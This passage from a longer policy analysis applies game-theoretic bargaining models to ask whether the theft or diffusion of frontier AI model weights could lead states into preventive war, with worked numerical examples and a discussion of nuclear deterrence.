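Fearon adds that very patient states may also fight if the smallest possible concession is too large. This matters for AI because a state cannot usefully hand over a tenth of a model's weights, so conceding any of the model means conceding all of it. A theft also transfers the whole model, but without the state agreeing to concede anything.

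### What the extra years are worth

War in Krainin's model also depends on how sure the leader is that the shift will happen. In the four-year example the leader prefers to fight by a narrow margin, 11.2 against 10.88. Suppose the shift may not happen, in which case the rival's chance will stay at 0.3. With δ at 0.95, the leader should then attack at once only if it is at least 94% sure that the shift will happen. For a shift that arrives within a year, 70% is enough. Few forecasts of technology four years ahead deserve 94% confidence, and it is even harder to forecast who will benefit from the technology.

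The leader can also use the time to catch up or to build defences. In the four-year case, any measure that reduces the total shift from 0.4 to 0.37 removes the motive for war. In the one-year case, the leader would have to reduce it to less than 0.28 in a quarter of the time.

Extra years also give the rival longer to compensate the leader, but only if it makes concessions while it is still weak. The limits in the table assume that the rival gives the leader the entire prize until the shift is complete. Suppose instead that they divide the prize each year according to that year's odds and split the savings from peace evenly. The leader's share then falls from 0.66 to 0.34, and with δ at 0.95 the leader would rather fight unless the shift took nearly sixty years. A slow shift is much safer if the rival makes large concessions early, but rising powers seldom believe they owe such concessions.

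In theory the rival could do better by giving up some of its power. Chadefaux proves that if states can bargain over the sources of their strength as well as the prize, no shift causes a war, however large or fast. But third parties, domestic politics and differences in patience can hinder such bargains. Fearon's peaceful result also assumes that the two sides are equally patient.

The wars over the slowest shifts need a δ of about 0.99, which means caring half as much about the world in 69 years as about today's. The people who decide on wars usually expect to be in office for a few years, though some governments plan that far ahead for forests and pensions. At a δ of 0.95 or less, Krainin's result covers only shifts that last no more than a few years. That may still be long enough to matter for AI, since several generations of models can appear in that time.

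Dominant powers may also fail to notice a slow rise, or fail to agree that it is a threat. Duan, in *Power transition in process*, argues that they find it hard to identify a challenger early, partly because a rising state may be accommodating while it is weak. This difficulty makes an early preventive war less likely, but it could also mean that the dominant power notices the threat only when the remaining shift looks sudden.

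The historical record suggests that whether a power shift leads to war depends mostly on things other than its speed. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (Schweller, 1992) found that power shifts had only sometimes led to war, and that no democracy had ever started a preventive one. Declining democracies had instead accommodated the rising state, formed alliances or built up their own strength. (The paper predates the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many scholars call a preventive war.) *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) examined twelve shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945 and argued that the declining state's military strategy mattered most. States that planned to win by rapid manoeuvre were likely to attack, while those that expected a war of attrition let the shift pass. In the model's terms, a plan for a quick victory makes d look small, and a small d makes both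 fast and slow shifts more dangerous. A leading state that believed it could disable a rival's AI programme in a few days might therefore attack in response to diffusion that it would otherwise have tolerated.

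## The view that fear of a hidden theft matters more than the theft

Unlike diffusion, theft is deliberate, and the rival will try to hide it, so the leader may have to decide whether to go to war without knowing if the rival has stolen anything. On this view, the uncertainty is more dangerous than the stolen model, because it can cause a war over a theft that never happened.

### Theft as a choice

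Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study a state that can pay for extra military power. The power arrives one period later, and the other state can attack before then. In the case of a theft, the rival pays to steal a model and prepare to use it. The leader may or may not detect the theft, but it never gets a false alarm. The simplest version has only two periods, and in it a war stops the theft from taking effect but does not settle the dispute for good.

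Suppose again that the theft would raise the rival's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.7, and that war destroys a fifth of the prize. The rival could then get 0.56 by force in the second period instead of 0.24. With δ at 0.95, this gain is worth 0.304 today. War would destroy only 0.2, so the leader would attack if it detected the theft. Suppose also that carrying out the theft lowers the rival's payoff by 0.1. If the leader were sure to detect it, the rival would lose 0.1 and gain nothing, so it would not steal and the leader would have no reason to attack.

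A theft that moved less power would not cause a war either. If the rival gained less than 0.2, the leader would tolerate the theft, and the rival could steal openly.

War becomes possible when the theft is valuable and easy to hide. If the leader expected no theft, it would never attack without evidence, and the rival could get away with a fait accompli. If the leader expected a theft every time, it would attack even when it saw nothing, and the rival would not gain from stealing. The only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable, with the rival sometimes stealing and the leader sometimes attacking on suspicion alone.

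| Leader's chance of detecting a theft | How often the rival steals | Chance of war | Share of wars in which the rival had stolen nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 67% | 34% |
| 20% | 71% | 65% | 27% |
| 50% | 79% | 60% | 12% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | none |

The direction of the effects is more informative than the percentages, which are not forecasts because governments do not decide on war at random. Better detection makes war less likely and makes mistaken wars a smaller share of the total. The chance of war falls only slightly until detection reaches about 67%, at which point the chance drops from 57% to zero because stealing is no longer worthwhile. A modest improvement in security could therefore have a very small or very large effect on the chance of war, depending on the starting level of detection.

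Cheap thefts are harder to deter. If stealing cost the rival 0.02 instead of 0.1, the leader would have to detect 93% of thefts. Copying a file costs far less than building a nuclear weapon, so 93% may be the more realistic figure. The leader can make theft more expensive, though, by guarding the file.

In a longer version of the model, a preventive war keeps the rival from trying again for a set number of years. Debs and Monteiro find that the longer this delay, the more likely the war is to hit a state that was not stealing. With the same numbers and a 50% chance of detection, the rival steals in about 5% of the years in which it could if a war would set it back by one year, and in 1.4% if a war would set it back by five.

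The rival steals less often because a leader that can gain five safe years by attacking is willing to act on weaker suspicion. But the leader attacks without evidence as often as before, since that risk stops the rival from stealing every year. So the share of attacks that hit an innocent rival rises from 95% to 99%. Both shares are extreme because, in this version, stolen power lasts forever and the rival loses little by stealing. A government that believed it could cripple a rival's AI programme for years might therefore go to war on very poor evidence.

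### A yearly chance of losing the lead

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a theft always succeeds unless the leader attacks. Real spies often fail, and the leader can at best estimate their odds. Bas and Coe's *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) includes such odds in its model. The leader has a new military technology, and each year there is some chance, λ, that the rival acquires it too, through routes that include espionage and the rival's own research. The fear of theft can then be expressed as a yearly probability.

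Neither state controls λ in the model. Bas and Coe think this assumption is reasonable if the technology is worth far more to the rival than it costs and the two sides cannot monitor each other well enough to enforce a ban. Both conditions probably hold for a frontier AI model.

Their Proposition 1 is the familiar result that after the shift, when both states have the technology, they settle at once on a permanent division instead of fighting. Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.8 while it alone has the technology and 0.5 once both have it, and that war costs each side 0.05 a year forever, whoever wins. After the rival catches up, the leader can keep at most 0.55 of the prize.

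Proposition 2 concerns the years before that. Let m be the leader's chance of winning while it has a monopoly, s its chance once both states have the technology, and c_L and c_R the yearly costs of war to the leader and the rival. War follows if

m − c_L + δλ(m − s)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δλ(c_L + c_R)/(1 − δ).

With δ at 0.9, this becomes 0.75 + 2.7λ > 1 + 0.9λ, so war follows if λ is greater than about 0.14. The next table compares the value of war to the leader, which is always 7.5, with the value of the best peace available, in which the rival gives up the whole prize every year until it gets the technology.

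| Yearly chance that the rival gets the technology (λ) | Average wait | Value of the best peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 8.60 | A deal is possible |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 7.87 | A deal is possible |
| 0.14 | 7 years | 7.49 | War |
| 0.30 | 3 years | 6.72 | War |

If the technology would reduce the leader's chance of winning only to 0.7, no value of λ brings war, because the condition becomes 0.75 + 0.9λ > 1 + 0.9λ, which is never true. The likelihood of a shift in power matters only if the shift is larger than the two sides' combined cost of war. With the original shift in power, if war cost each side 0.1 a year, λ would have to exceed one in three to bring war, and at 0.15 each there would be no war. Greater patience lowers the λ needed for war. With δ at 0.95 and the original costs, a yearly chance of 7% is enough.

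A small risk of theft can matter when added to other risks. Suppose published research and hiring give the rival a 10% chance each year of acquiring the capability, and theft adds a separate 5% chance. Neither risk alone would lead to war, but together they raise λ to 14.5%, just above the threshold.

However, nobody has a good basis for choosing λ. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no public record of cases from which to estimate it. One adviser could defend 5% and another 30%, and in this example the choice between them determines whether there is a war.

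A high λ also means something different for the rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if espionage against an American superintelligence project works, America's adversaries may keep pace, and if it doesn't, the project may provoke them to use force. Better security would then give the leader less reason to attack but give the rival more.

### Waiting too long

So far λ, the rival's chance of success, has been the same every year. In practice it usually grows as the rival's spies and engineers make progress. Bas and Coe's Proposition 4 shows that in this case, if the shift in power is larger than the total cost of war, war's value to the leader relative to peace rises each year until λ stops growing.

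As in Krainin's model, the leader may put off a war it expects to fight. Suppose the rival's chance of success is 2% in the first year, then 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. With the numbers used above, the leader attacks in the first year when the chance is above 14%. It waits three years, avoiding the cost of war each time, and attacks at the start of the fourth. By then there is a 16% chance that the rival has already succeeded. Bas and Coe call a rival that succeeds before the attack "lucky", and they suggest that the Soviet Union was lucky when it tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

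Earlier models could not produce this result, because the shift in power either came on a known date or had only one chance to happen. The result also changes how to read a leader's inaction. A government that lets its rival catch up may have decided that war was not worth fighting, or it may have meant to attack later and missed its chance.

The rival can improve its chance of getting the technology by hiding its progress. If the leader could follow every step, it would wait until success was certain within the year and then attack, and the rival would never get the technology. Suppose instead that the leader knows only that the rival will succeed at some point in the next ten years, with every year equally likely. The chance of success in the coming year starts at one in ten, rises to one in nine after a year without success, and keeps rising. It passes 14% at the start of the fourth year,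 and the leader attacks then, by which time the rival has had a 30% chance of succeeding. If the leader knows only that the date falls within the next twenty years, it waits until the start of the fourteenth year, and the rival's chance of succeeding first rises to 65%.

Secrecy therefore makes war less likely in Bas and Coe's model, whereas it makes war possible in Debs and Monteiro's. The difference comes from what the leader is unsure about. In Bas and Coe's model, the leader knows that the rival is trying but has to guess when it will succeed. In Debs and Monteiro's, the leader does not know whether the rival is trying, and a threat of war that would deter a visible attempt may fail to deter a hidden one. A leader worried about stolen weights is likely to be unsure both whether a rival is trying to steal them and when it will succeed.

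A rival would say that its progress was slow whether or not that was true, so Bas and Coe conclude that the leader would ignore any such claim it could not check. A rival that really was making slow progress might accept full inspections to avoid an attack, and these could reassure the leader, but a stolen file is much harder to inspect than a reactor.

### Attacking on suspicion

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) presents a later model in which the rival chooses each year whether to pursue the weapon and must complete two stages to get it. Each year the leader has some chance of learning which stage the rival has reached, and otherwise it learns nothing.

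If there is no agreement to stop the programme, the rival always carries on, because in the model it loses nothing by trying and gets better terms if it succeeds. The leader attacks if it learns that the rival has reached the second stage, provided the coming shift is large and likely enough. If it learns that the rival is still in the first stage, the leader's suspicion falls back to zero. After enough years without news, it may attack anyway. Some of these wars are mistaken, because the rival was trying but had made too little progress to justify an attack.

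A theft also has two stages if the rival must copy the weights and then find the chips and engineers to use them. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance each year of stealing the weights and, because it is short of chips, only a 25% chance each year of putting a stolen copy to use. After one year without news, the leader should think it 24% likely that the rival has an unused copy. That probability rises to 51% after three years and 65% after five, and it keeps rising towards certainty.

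If the rival has plenty of chips and an 80% chance of using a stolen copy within a year, the leader's suspicion never rises above 11%. A rival that had a copy would probably have used it by now, so the absence of news is evidence that there was no theft. A chip shortage therefore gives the leader more time to act after a theft, but it also lets suspicion grow for longer when no theft has happened.

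Better intelligence can make the rival more likely to get the technology. Suppose the yearly chance of learning the rival's stage rises from 10% to 50% (with the 30% and 25% from the chip-short case). If the leader is very nervous and attacks after a single year without news, the rival's chance of eventual success rises from 8% to 12%. The extra news mostly shows that the rival is still in the first stage, so the leader holds off and the rival gets more time. If the leader attacks only on proof, the rival's chance falls from 77% to 40%. Mistaken wars become less likely with the nervous leader and remain impossible with the leader who waits for proof.

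Bas and Coe also find that a rival that becomes much better at completing either stage of developing the weapon is generally less likely to get it, because the leader attacks so much sooner. A country with many idle chips might therefore have good reason to hide them.

The historical record gives the model some support. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the article, puts the likelihood of a preventive attack at about 6% when intelligence estimated that a nuclear programme was within four years of success, and at 1.9% when it estimated that success was further off. Attacks were rare even when the weapon seemed close, which suggests that the losses expected from war or the lack of a good target usually kept states from attacking.

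### Risks that never look urgent

The nuclear programmes behind these models leave physical traces, such as reactors and test sites, and a leader can watch them grow. The preparations for a theft are much smaller, and many take place inside the leader's own companies, where a spy might recruit an employee or plant malicious software. A successful operation may leave no visible sign until the file has gone, so the leader's estimate of λ may stay roughly level for years and never come close to 1.

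A steady risk of theft gives the leader less reason to go to war at any one moment. Suppose the leader puts the chance of a damaging theft at 8% a year. That is below the 14% threshold, so it has no reason to attack this year or next. Yet the chance of a theft over ten years is 57%. On these numbers, the leader would probably be surprised by a theft and lose its monopoly without ever having had a reason to attack.

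An alarm could suddenly change this. Suppose the usual risk is 5% a year, and a security team then finds signs of an intrusion but cannot tell whether the weights were stolen. If the alarm is false, the leader will find out within a year and go back to a peace worth 8.6. If it is real, the rival will be using the model by then. On the earlier numbers, the leader prefers to attack if it thinks the alarm is more than about 45% likely to be real. A leader that attacked at 45% would be acting on a false alarm more often than not. Debs and Monteiro's model leaves out this danger because its warnings are always true.

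All three models also assume that the leader knows when the rival has succeeded. A nuclear test is hard to miss, but a state could use a stolen model to plan operations or speed up its own research without telling anyone. If so, the leader can no longer take reassurance from the absence of news. If the chance of theft is 30% a year, then after three years the leader should think there is a 66% chance that the rival has stolen the model, however many chips the rival has.

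The leader might also attack too late. A war against a rival that is already using the model is worth only 4.5 to the leader, while peace could be worth 5.5. Even a leader certain of the theft should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 60% chance that the copy is already in full use. But a rival that keeps its new strength secret cannot use it to demand better terms. It has to reveal what it has, and the leader may not believe it.

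Bas and Coe's 2012 model fits theft least well in assuming that no one can control λ, the yearly risk. The leader can lower that risk by guarding its weights. If better security would cut it from 20% to 10%, the leader in the example would rather give up as much as 7% of the prize every year for that security than fight. Even moderately effective security is therefore a much better option than preventive war.

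The rival might also choose to steal less if it expected to be caught and punished, and the two states might agree on limits. Bas and Coe later argued that a deal to stop a nuclear programme is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. A late deal depends on the threat of immediate conflict, and if a theft gives no warning, there may be no late stage in which to make such a deal.

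Like Powell's model, these models assume that a war reliably prevents or delays the shift in power. That may be untrue if a copy of the file survives. Bas and Coe say that a limited attack would have the same causes as a full war, although the attacker might have to strike again.

Another problem is that a stolen AI model soon goes out of date. In the 2012 model, a single technology shifts the balance permanently, and Bas and Coe expect war to be more likely when a shift is large, probable and durable. The leader in AI would instead have to fear repeated thefts, each doing less damage than the permanent loss in these examples. That fear is a better reason to keep improving security than to start a war.

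## The view that a theft moves too little power to be worth a war

All the calculations so far are based on a sizeable change in the odds of winning a war. James Fearon, whose 1995 article made the commitment problem a standard explanation for war, doubts that advanced AI would change those odds much between nuclear-armed countries. He explains why in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the collection.

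Fearon's chapter is about a state that gets AGI before anyone else. He uses "AGI" loosely, for anything from today's systems to AI far beyond human ability. He does not discuss theft, but if being the only state with the best AI brings no decisive military advantage, a thief should gain even less, since its victim still has the model.

### How nuclear weapons protect a weak state

Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that could still be used after an enemy attack, can therefore protect a state that is weak in every other way. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945 such a country would have needed a powerful ally to be safe from a determined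 great power. Today none of its richer enemies can safely invade it, and America's thousands of extra warheads have not helped America stop North Korea from building its own. Even huge economic growth from AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power.

Fearon accepts that nuclear powers can still fight. He compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger or more skilful side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares matters at least as much to the outcome as how strong it is.

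Suppose that each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, and that the leader would lose 20 by giving way in some dispute and the rival only 5. The leader would accept up to a 20% risk of nuclear war rather than give way, and the rival no more than 5%, so the leader can prevail by taking a risk that the rival won't accept. These numbers would stay the same even if a stolen AI model doubled the strength of the rival's army. But the leader would be in the weaker position if it attacked the rival's territory to destroy the stolen copy, because the rival would probably care more about the outcome.

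### Thousands of steps that nobody can test

According to Fearon, AI could undo all this only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed an enemy's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that missing even one submarine could be catastrophic, since it might carry as many as 200 warheads.

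Fearon's main objection is that such a strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the whole strike would succeed only 37% of the time. At 99% each, the chance would be less than one in 20,000. Real plans include backups, so this calculation is too simple, but it shows how much the odds can change with small differences in reliability that an attacker could not measure beforehand. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could estimate the odds reliably, because it would have no real attempts to learn from.

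*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be to justify a first strike. If the strike succeeds with probability π and retaliation would cost D, the prize must be worth at least (1 − π)D/π, leaving aside the cost of the attack itself. With a 50% chance of success, the prize must be worth as much as retaliation would cost. With a 90% chance, it must still be worth a ninth as much, and few disputes are worth that when retaliation would destroy a country's cities. The same paper argues that a race to AGI lacks this deterrent, because the winner would be so dominant that no one could strike back. Most of Fearon's chapter argues against that assumption.

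The defender can also make an attack harder, often without matching the attacker's technology. It can build decoys, disconnect its command computers from outside networks, or move missile submarines into a large lake such as Superior or Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

Missile defence has similar problems. An attacker can use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid the defences by smuggling in small bombs or sending them by sea. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defence. Winter-Levy mentioned a proposed American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and still stop only an attack from an arsenal the size of North Korea's.

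Fearon concedes that anyone can defeat his argument by imagining a powerful enough AI. If it could control the minds of a country's generals, deterrence would fail, though that would not be the country's most serious problem. He finds it more useful to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not, for instance, predict a general's line of attack if the general chose it by tossing a coin in private. It could design a better weapon, but people would still have to build factories, train soldiers and settle thousands of disagreements before an army could use it. A thief would have to do all of this work too, and also find the chips to run its copy.

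### The condition for war with nuclear weapons

Under Powell's condition, war follows if the rival's gain from waiting is larger than the losses that peace avoids. Nuclear weapons reduce that gain, because the rival cannot take much from the leader by force even after the theft. They also increase the losses that peace avoids, because war would be so destructive.

Suppose a theft would raise the rival's chance of winning from 0.3 to only 0.35, instead of 0.7, and war would destroy 60% of the prize instead of 20%. The table shows the effect of each change, with δ still at 0.95.

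| Share that war destroys and peace saves (d) | Rival's chance of winning after the theft | Rival's gain from waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.292 | War |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.026 | A deal is possible |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.146 | A deal is possible |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.013 | A deal is possible |

Either change alone makes a deal possible. With both changes, fighting immediately is worth 5.6 to the leader, while peace can be worth up to 17.3. The rival still cannot make a binding promise to leave the leader alone, but the leader has less need of one because it can retaliate.

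A 50% chance of nuclear escalation is enough to make the average loss 60%, if a conventional war would destroy a fifth of the prize and a nuclear war all of it. Even with the larger theft, a deal is possible if the leader thinks the chance that the war would turn nuclear is more than about 8%. The necessary chance is lower still if the two sides' losses in a nuclear war would exceed the value of the prize.

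### What if leaders believe otherwise?

Karl Mueller, who has studied preventive attack for RAND, argues in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a government that expected a rival's AI to be decisive might attack even if Fearon is right that the advantage would be small. For that to happen, AI would have to give the government a motive to use force, and deterrence would also have to fail. Mueller thinks deterrence will usually prevent major wars between great powers, because everyone can see how much harm they would do.

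He also suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of it themselves. They would then prioritize espionage, and attacking American AI developers could be counterproductive because China would be hoping to steal the models they were building.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is more worried. In his chapter he warns that if a state believed another was close to developing AI that could neutralise its nuclear deterrent, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, even if its information were incomplete. He notes that the Cold War powers had years to work out ideas such as mutually assured destruction, whereas AI could transform the situation within weeks or months.

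The calculation above leaves out the case Brundage warns about, because it assumes that war would be as destructive after the theft as before it. Suppose instead that war would destroy 60% of the prize today, but the leader expects the theft to leave it unable to retaliate. The rival could then take everything from the next year on. Peace would be worth only this year's prize, 1, while fighting would be worth 5.6, so the leader would attack despite the destruction. Nuclear deterrence therefore prevents a preventive war only if the leader expects to keep its deterrent.

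The leader would have to be very sure that the theft was about to disarm it. If the theft would otherwise cause only the small shift in the table, the leader should attack only if it puts the chance of being disarmed at 72% or higher. If war now would destroy 90% of the prize, that threshold rises to 98%. Real leaders may not weigh the odds so carefully, and fear could push their estimates up.

Brundage's scenario fits the AI race as a whole better than it fits theft. A leader whose model is stolen can use its own copy to find and fix weaknesses in its nuclear forces. A laggard without such a model has more reason to fear for its deterrent. Fearon also doubts that a government would plan a first strike just because AI had improved its chances. He thinks the greater danger is a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

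### Command networks, costs and delays

Some of the more specific replies to Fearon concern the networks that carry orders to nuclear forces. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said AI might threaten these networks in several ways, such as tracking mobile command posts, and that cyberattacks were the most plausible. Even a temporary disruption might delay an order to retaliate long enough for the attacker to find more launchers and submarines.

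A cyberattack on a nuclear command network would be difficult. The American network has more than 150 systems and is probably among the best protected in the country. An intruder that stayed inside would risk discovery, and a victim that found it might think a nuclear attack was beginning. The attacker also could not test the malicious software on the real target. Even a successful attack on the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. Fearon adds that the disruption would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

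Still, outsiders cannot judge how well these networks would hold up, and the governments that run them may not know either. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it. Both sides might then expect to win, and private information could cause a war even where a commitment problem would not.

A second reply is that AI could make a disarming strike affordable. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost has been the main obstacle to such strikes, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. A state with a large lead in AI could then deploy many radar satellites to find submarines, and many space-based interceptors to stop the missiles that survived the strike. In one of his examples, an interceptor costs $10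 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, until AI reduces the price of the interceptor to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, however, and a tenfold one would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

Fearon's objection about testing still applies if hardware gets cheaper, because a government with ten times as many satellites still could not rehearse the whole attack. Pimpale's argument also depends on a wide gap between the two sides' AI, which theft narrows, so if he is right, a state that has failed to steal anything has the most reason to worry.

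Delay is a more serious problem for Fearon, who relies on the defender to develop countermeasures in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nuclear forces change very slowly. American shipbuilders began the first of a new class of missile submarines in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031. The class should serve until late in the century. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. The next decade would then bring a century of advances, before the last of those submarines had gone on its first patrol.

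Winter-Levy agrees that if AI improves faster than states can adapt, there could be dangerous periods in which some nuclear forces are vulnerable. A state might not notice such a period beginning, because a rival could become much better at analysing the satellite images it already has without building anything visible. But some countermeasures are simple and quick, such as hanging netting over roads or driving mobile launchers faster. Nuclear forces have also been partly vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

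Fearon may also set the standard too high by asking whether AI could make a first strike or a defence almost perfect. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over whether less than that would matter. Most academics think it makes little difference whether an attacker destroys 90% of an enemy's weapons, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and have planned to limit the damage.

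If those governments are right, AI could shift power between nuclear states without disarming either of them. In the earlier auction, the rival would accept only a 5% risk of nuclear war, because it would lose 5 by giving way and 100 in a nuclear war. Suppose it uses a stolen model to improve its targeting and defences, so that it would lose only 20 in a nuclear war. It would then accept a risk of up to 25%, more than the leader's 20%, and the leader would have to give way. The leader could use the same AI to restore the threat, so the rival's advantage might not last. But the two sides would then be in a nuclear arms race, which Fearon accepts would be costly and dangerous. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals because of perceived gaps in deterrence.

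### Conflicts that nuclear weapons do not prevent

Fearon's conclusion is about large wars of conquest against nuclear powers, and it does not rule out smaller wars. Mueller notes in his chapter that a limited attack below some uncertain threshold would have little or no chance of provoking a nuclear reply. Suppose a leader believed that sabotaging or bombing a few data centres carried a 3% risk of nuclear war. That risk is below the 8% in the calculation above, so a theft that shifted power as much as in that example could still lead the leader to attack. The leader might also be underestimating the risk, since small wars can escalate.

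The dispute over Taiwan might be especially dangerous. Fearon thinks AI could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A stolen model that improved Chinese targeting could therefore change the odds of a war over Taiwan, even if neither country could conquer the other. Fearon expects AI to favour the defender on the whole, because attackers must cross open ground where better sensors can find them. But he allows that a state could gain a large but brief advantage if it could clear enemy malware from its own systems while disabling its opponent's systems. He also lists Taiwan, with Berlin, Cuba and Kashmir, as an issue that nuclear powers might risk nuclear war over.

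Nuclear weapons also give less protection against coercion over minor matters. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to defend its survival, but hardly to stop cyberattacks on its banks or keep its share of an export market. A rival with a stolen model might therefore win a series of small concessions. In Fearon's earlier work, concessions that each change the balance of power only slightly do not lead to war, so the leading state might suffer real losses without going to war.

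Fearon expects the worst effects of AI on national security to come from terrorists and other small groups, which could use it to make biological or chemical weapons or to spread distrust. A theft could add to this danger if the thief let the weights leak further. That would harm both states without giving either an advantage over the other, and Fearon thinks states may have a common interest in preventing it.

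The view is least reassuring when one side has no nuclear weapons. If the thief has none, the leader can attack it without fearing nuclear retaliation, so d may be low enough for the theft to cause a war. If the leader has none, a stolen model could greatly improve the thief's chance of conquering the leader. A nuclear-armed leader may also have allies that have no nuclear weapons and depend on its promise to defend them. A theft that barely affected the leader's own security could still endanger those allies, and the leader would then have to decide whether to risk its cities for them.

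## The view that theft can remove a commitment problem by ending a monopoly

In the arguments so far, the leader has usually been the state that stands to lose power. But a leader with a monopoly on very advanced AI might be able to dominate its rival, and could not convincingly promise beforehand to hold back. The rival would then be the one expecting to lose power, and would have a motive to attack while it still could. On this view, theft can make war less likely, because a rival that expects to regain equality by stealing the leader's model has less to fear from waiting.

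### A promise that nobody could enforce

Oscar Delaney, who studies AI and national security at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies Fearon's theory to this case in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025). The paper is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. States keep treaties partly because other countries trade and cooperate less with a state that breaks them. Delaney thinks a state that alone had ASI would have a better than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. With that advantage, other countries could no longer punish it, so its earlier promises would not bind it.

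Delaney does not think that ASI in another country's hands is intolerable in itself. If the leader could guarantee that it would share the new wealth and leave other countries alone, those countries would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

Two readers disagreed in the comments. One, who had looked into the question earlier in the year, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10% because it is very hard to disable a nuclear deterrent reliably, which is close to Fearon's reasoning. This reader expected governments to be sceptical too. The other thought that rivals would see ASI mostly as a harmless commercial product, and that its military uses would develop slowly, as those of computers did.

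The disagreement over the odds is large enough to decide whether there is a war. Suppose the two states are evenly matched today and only the leader will have ASI from next year. The leader then takes the whole prize if ASI gives it a decisive advantage, and otherwise the two states go on splitting the prize equally. With δ at 0.95 and a war that destroys a fifth of the prize, the rival should attack now if it thinks the chance of a decisive advantage is above about 26%, even if waiting would get it the whole prize this year. If war would destroy 40% of the prize, the threshold rises to 47%, so a chance of just over one half is barely enough to justify attacking.

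In a later article, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose its great-power status or its present government if the United States alone built ASI. He estimates a 60% chance that China would then take action that delayed the American project by at least six months, and he considers cyberattacks much more likely than missile strikes.

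Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think a government would be more likely to take such a risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

### Catching up and overtaking

The same article by Delaney lists theft among the reasons China might not attack. If the laggard can still steal weights when AI is rapidly improving itself, a large lead may never develop, and an attack would have nothing to prevent. The argument depends on the size of the gap, because reaching ASI a week before anyone else would not give a state supremacy if its rivals' systems were nearly as good.

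Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. If a rival can steal the model, that advantage is less enduring, and an early enough theft may prevent it from becoming overwhelming.

The next table uses Powell's condition to show how much this could matter. It again starts from two evenly matched states, with δ at 0.95 and a war that destroys a fifth of the prize. The third column gives what the rising state would gain by waiting, which must exceed 0.2 for war to follow.

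| What the states expect | Leader's chance of winning next year | Gain from waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader keeps its monopoly | 1.0 | 0.36 | The rival attacks |
| A theft closes most of the gap | 0.6 | 0.056 | A deal is possible |
| A theft puts the rival ahead | 0.1 | 0.284 | The leader attacks |

A deal is possible if both sides expect the leader's chance next year to be between about 0.21 and 0.79. A theft that lowers it into that range removes the rival's motive for war, but one that lowers it below the range creates a new commitment problem, because the rival then cannot credibly promise to hold back.

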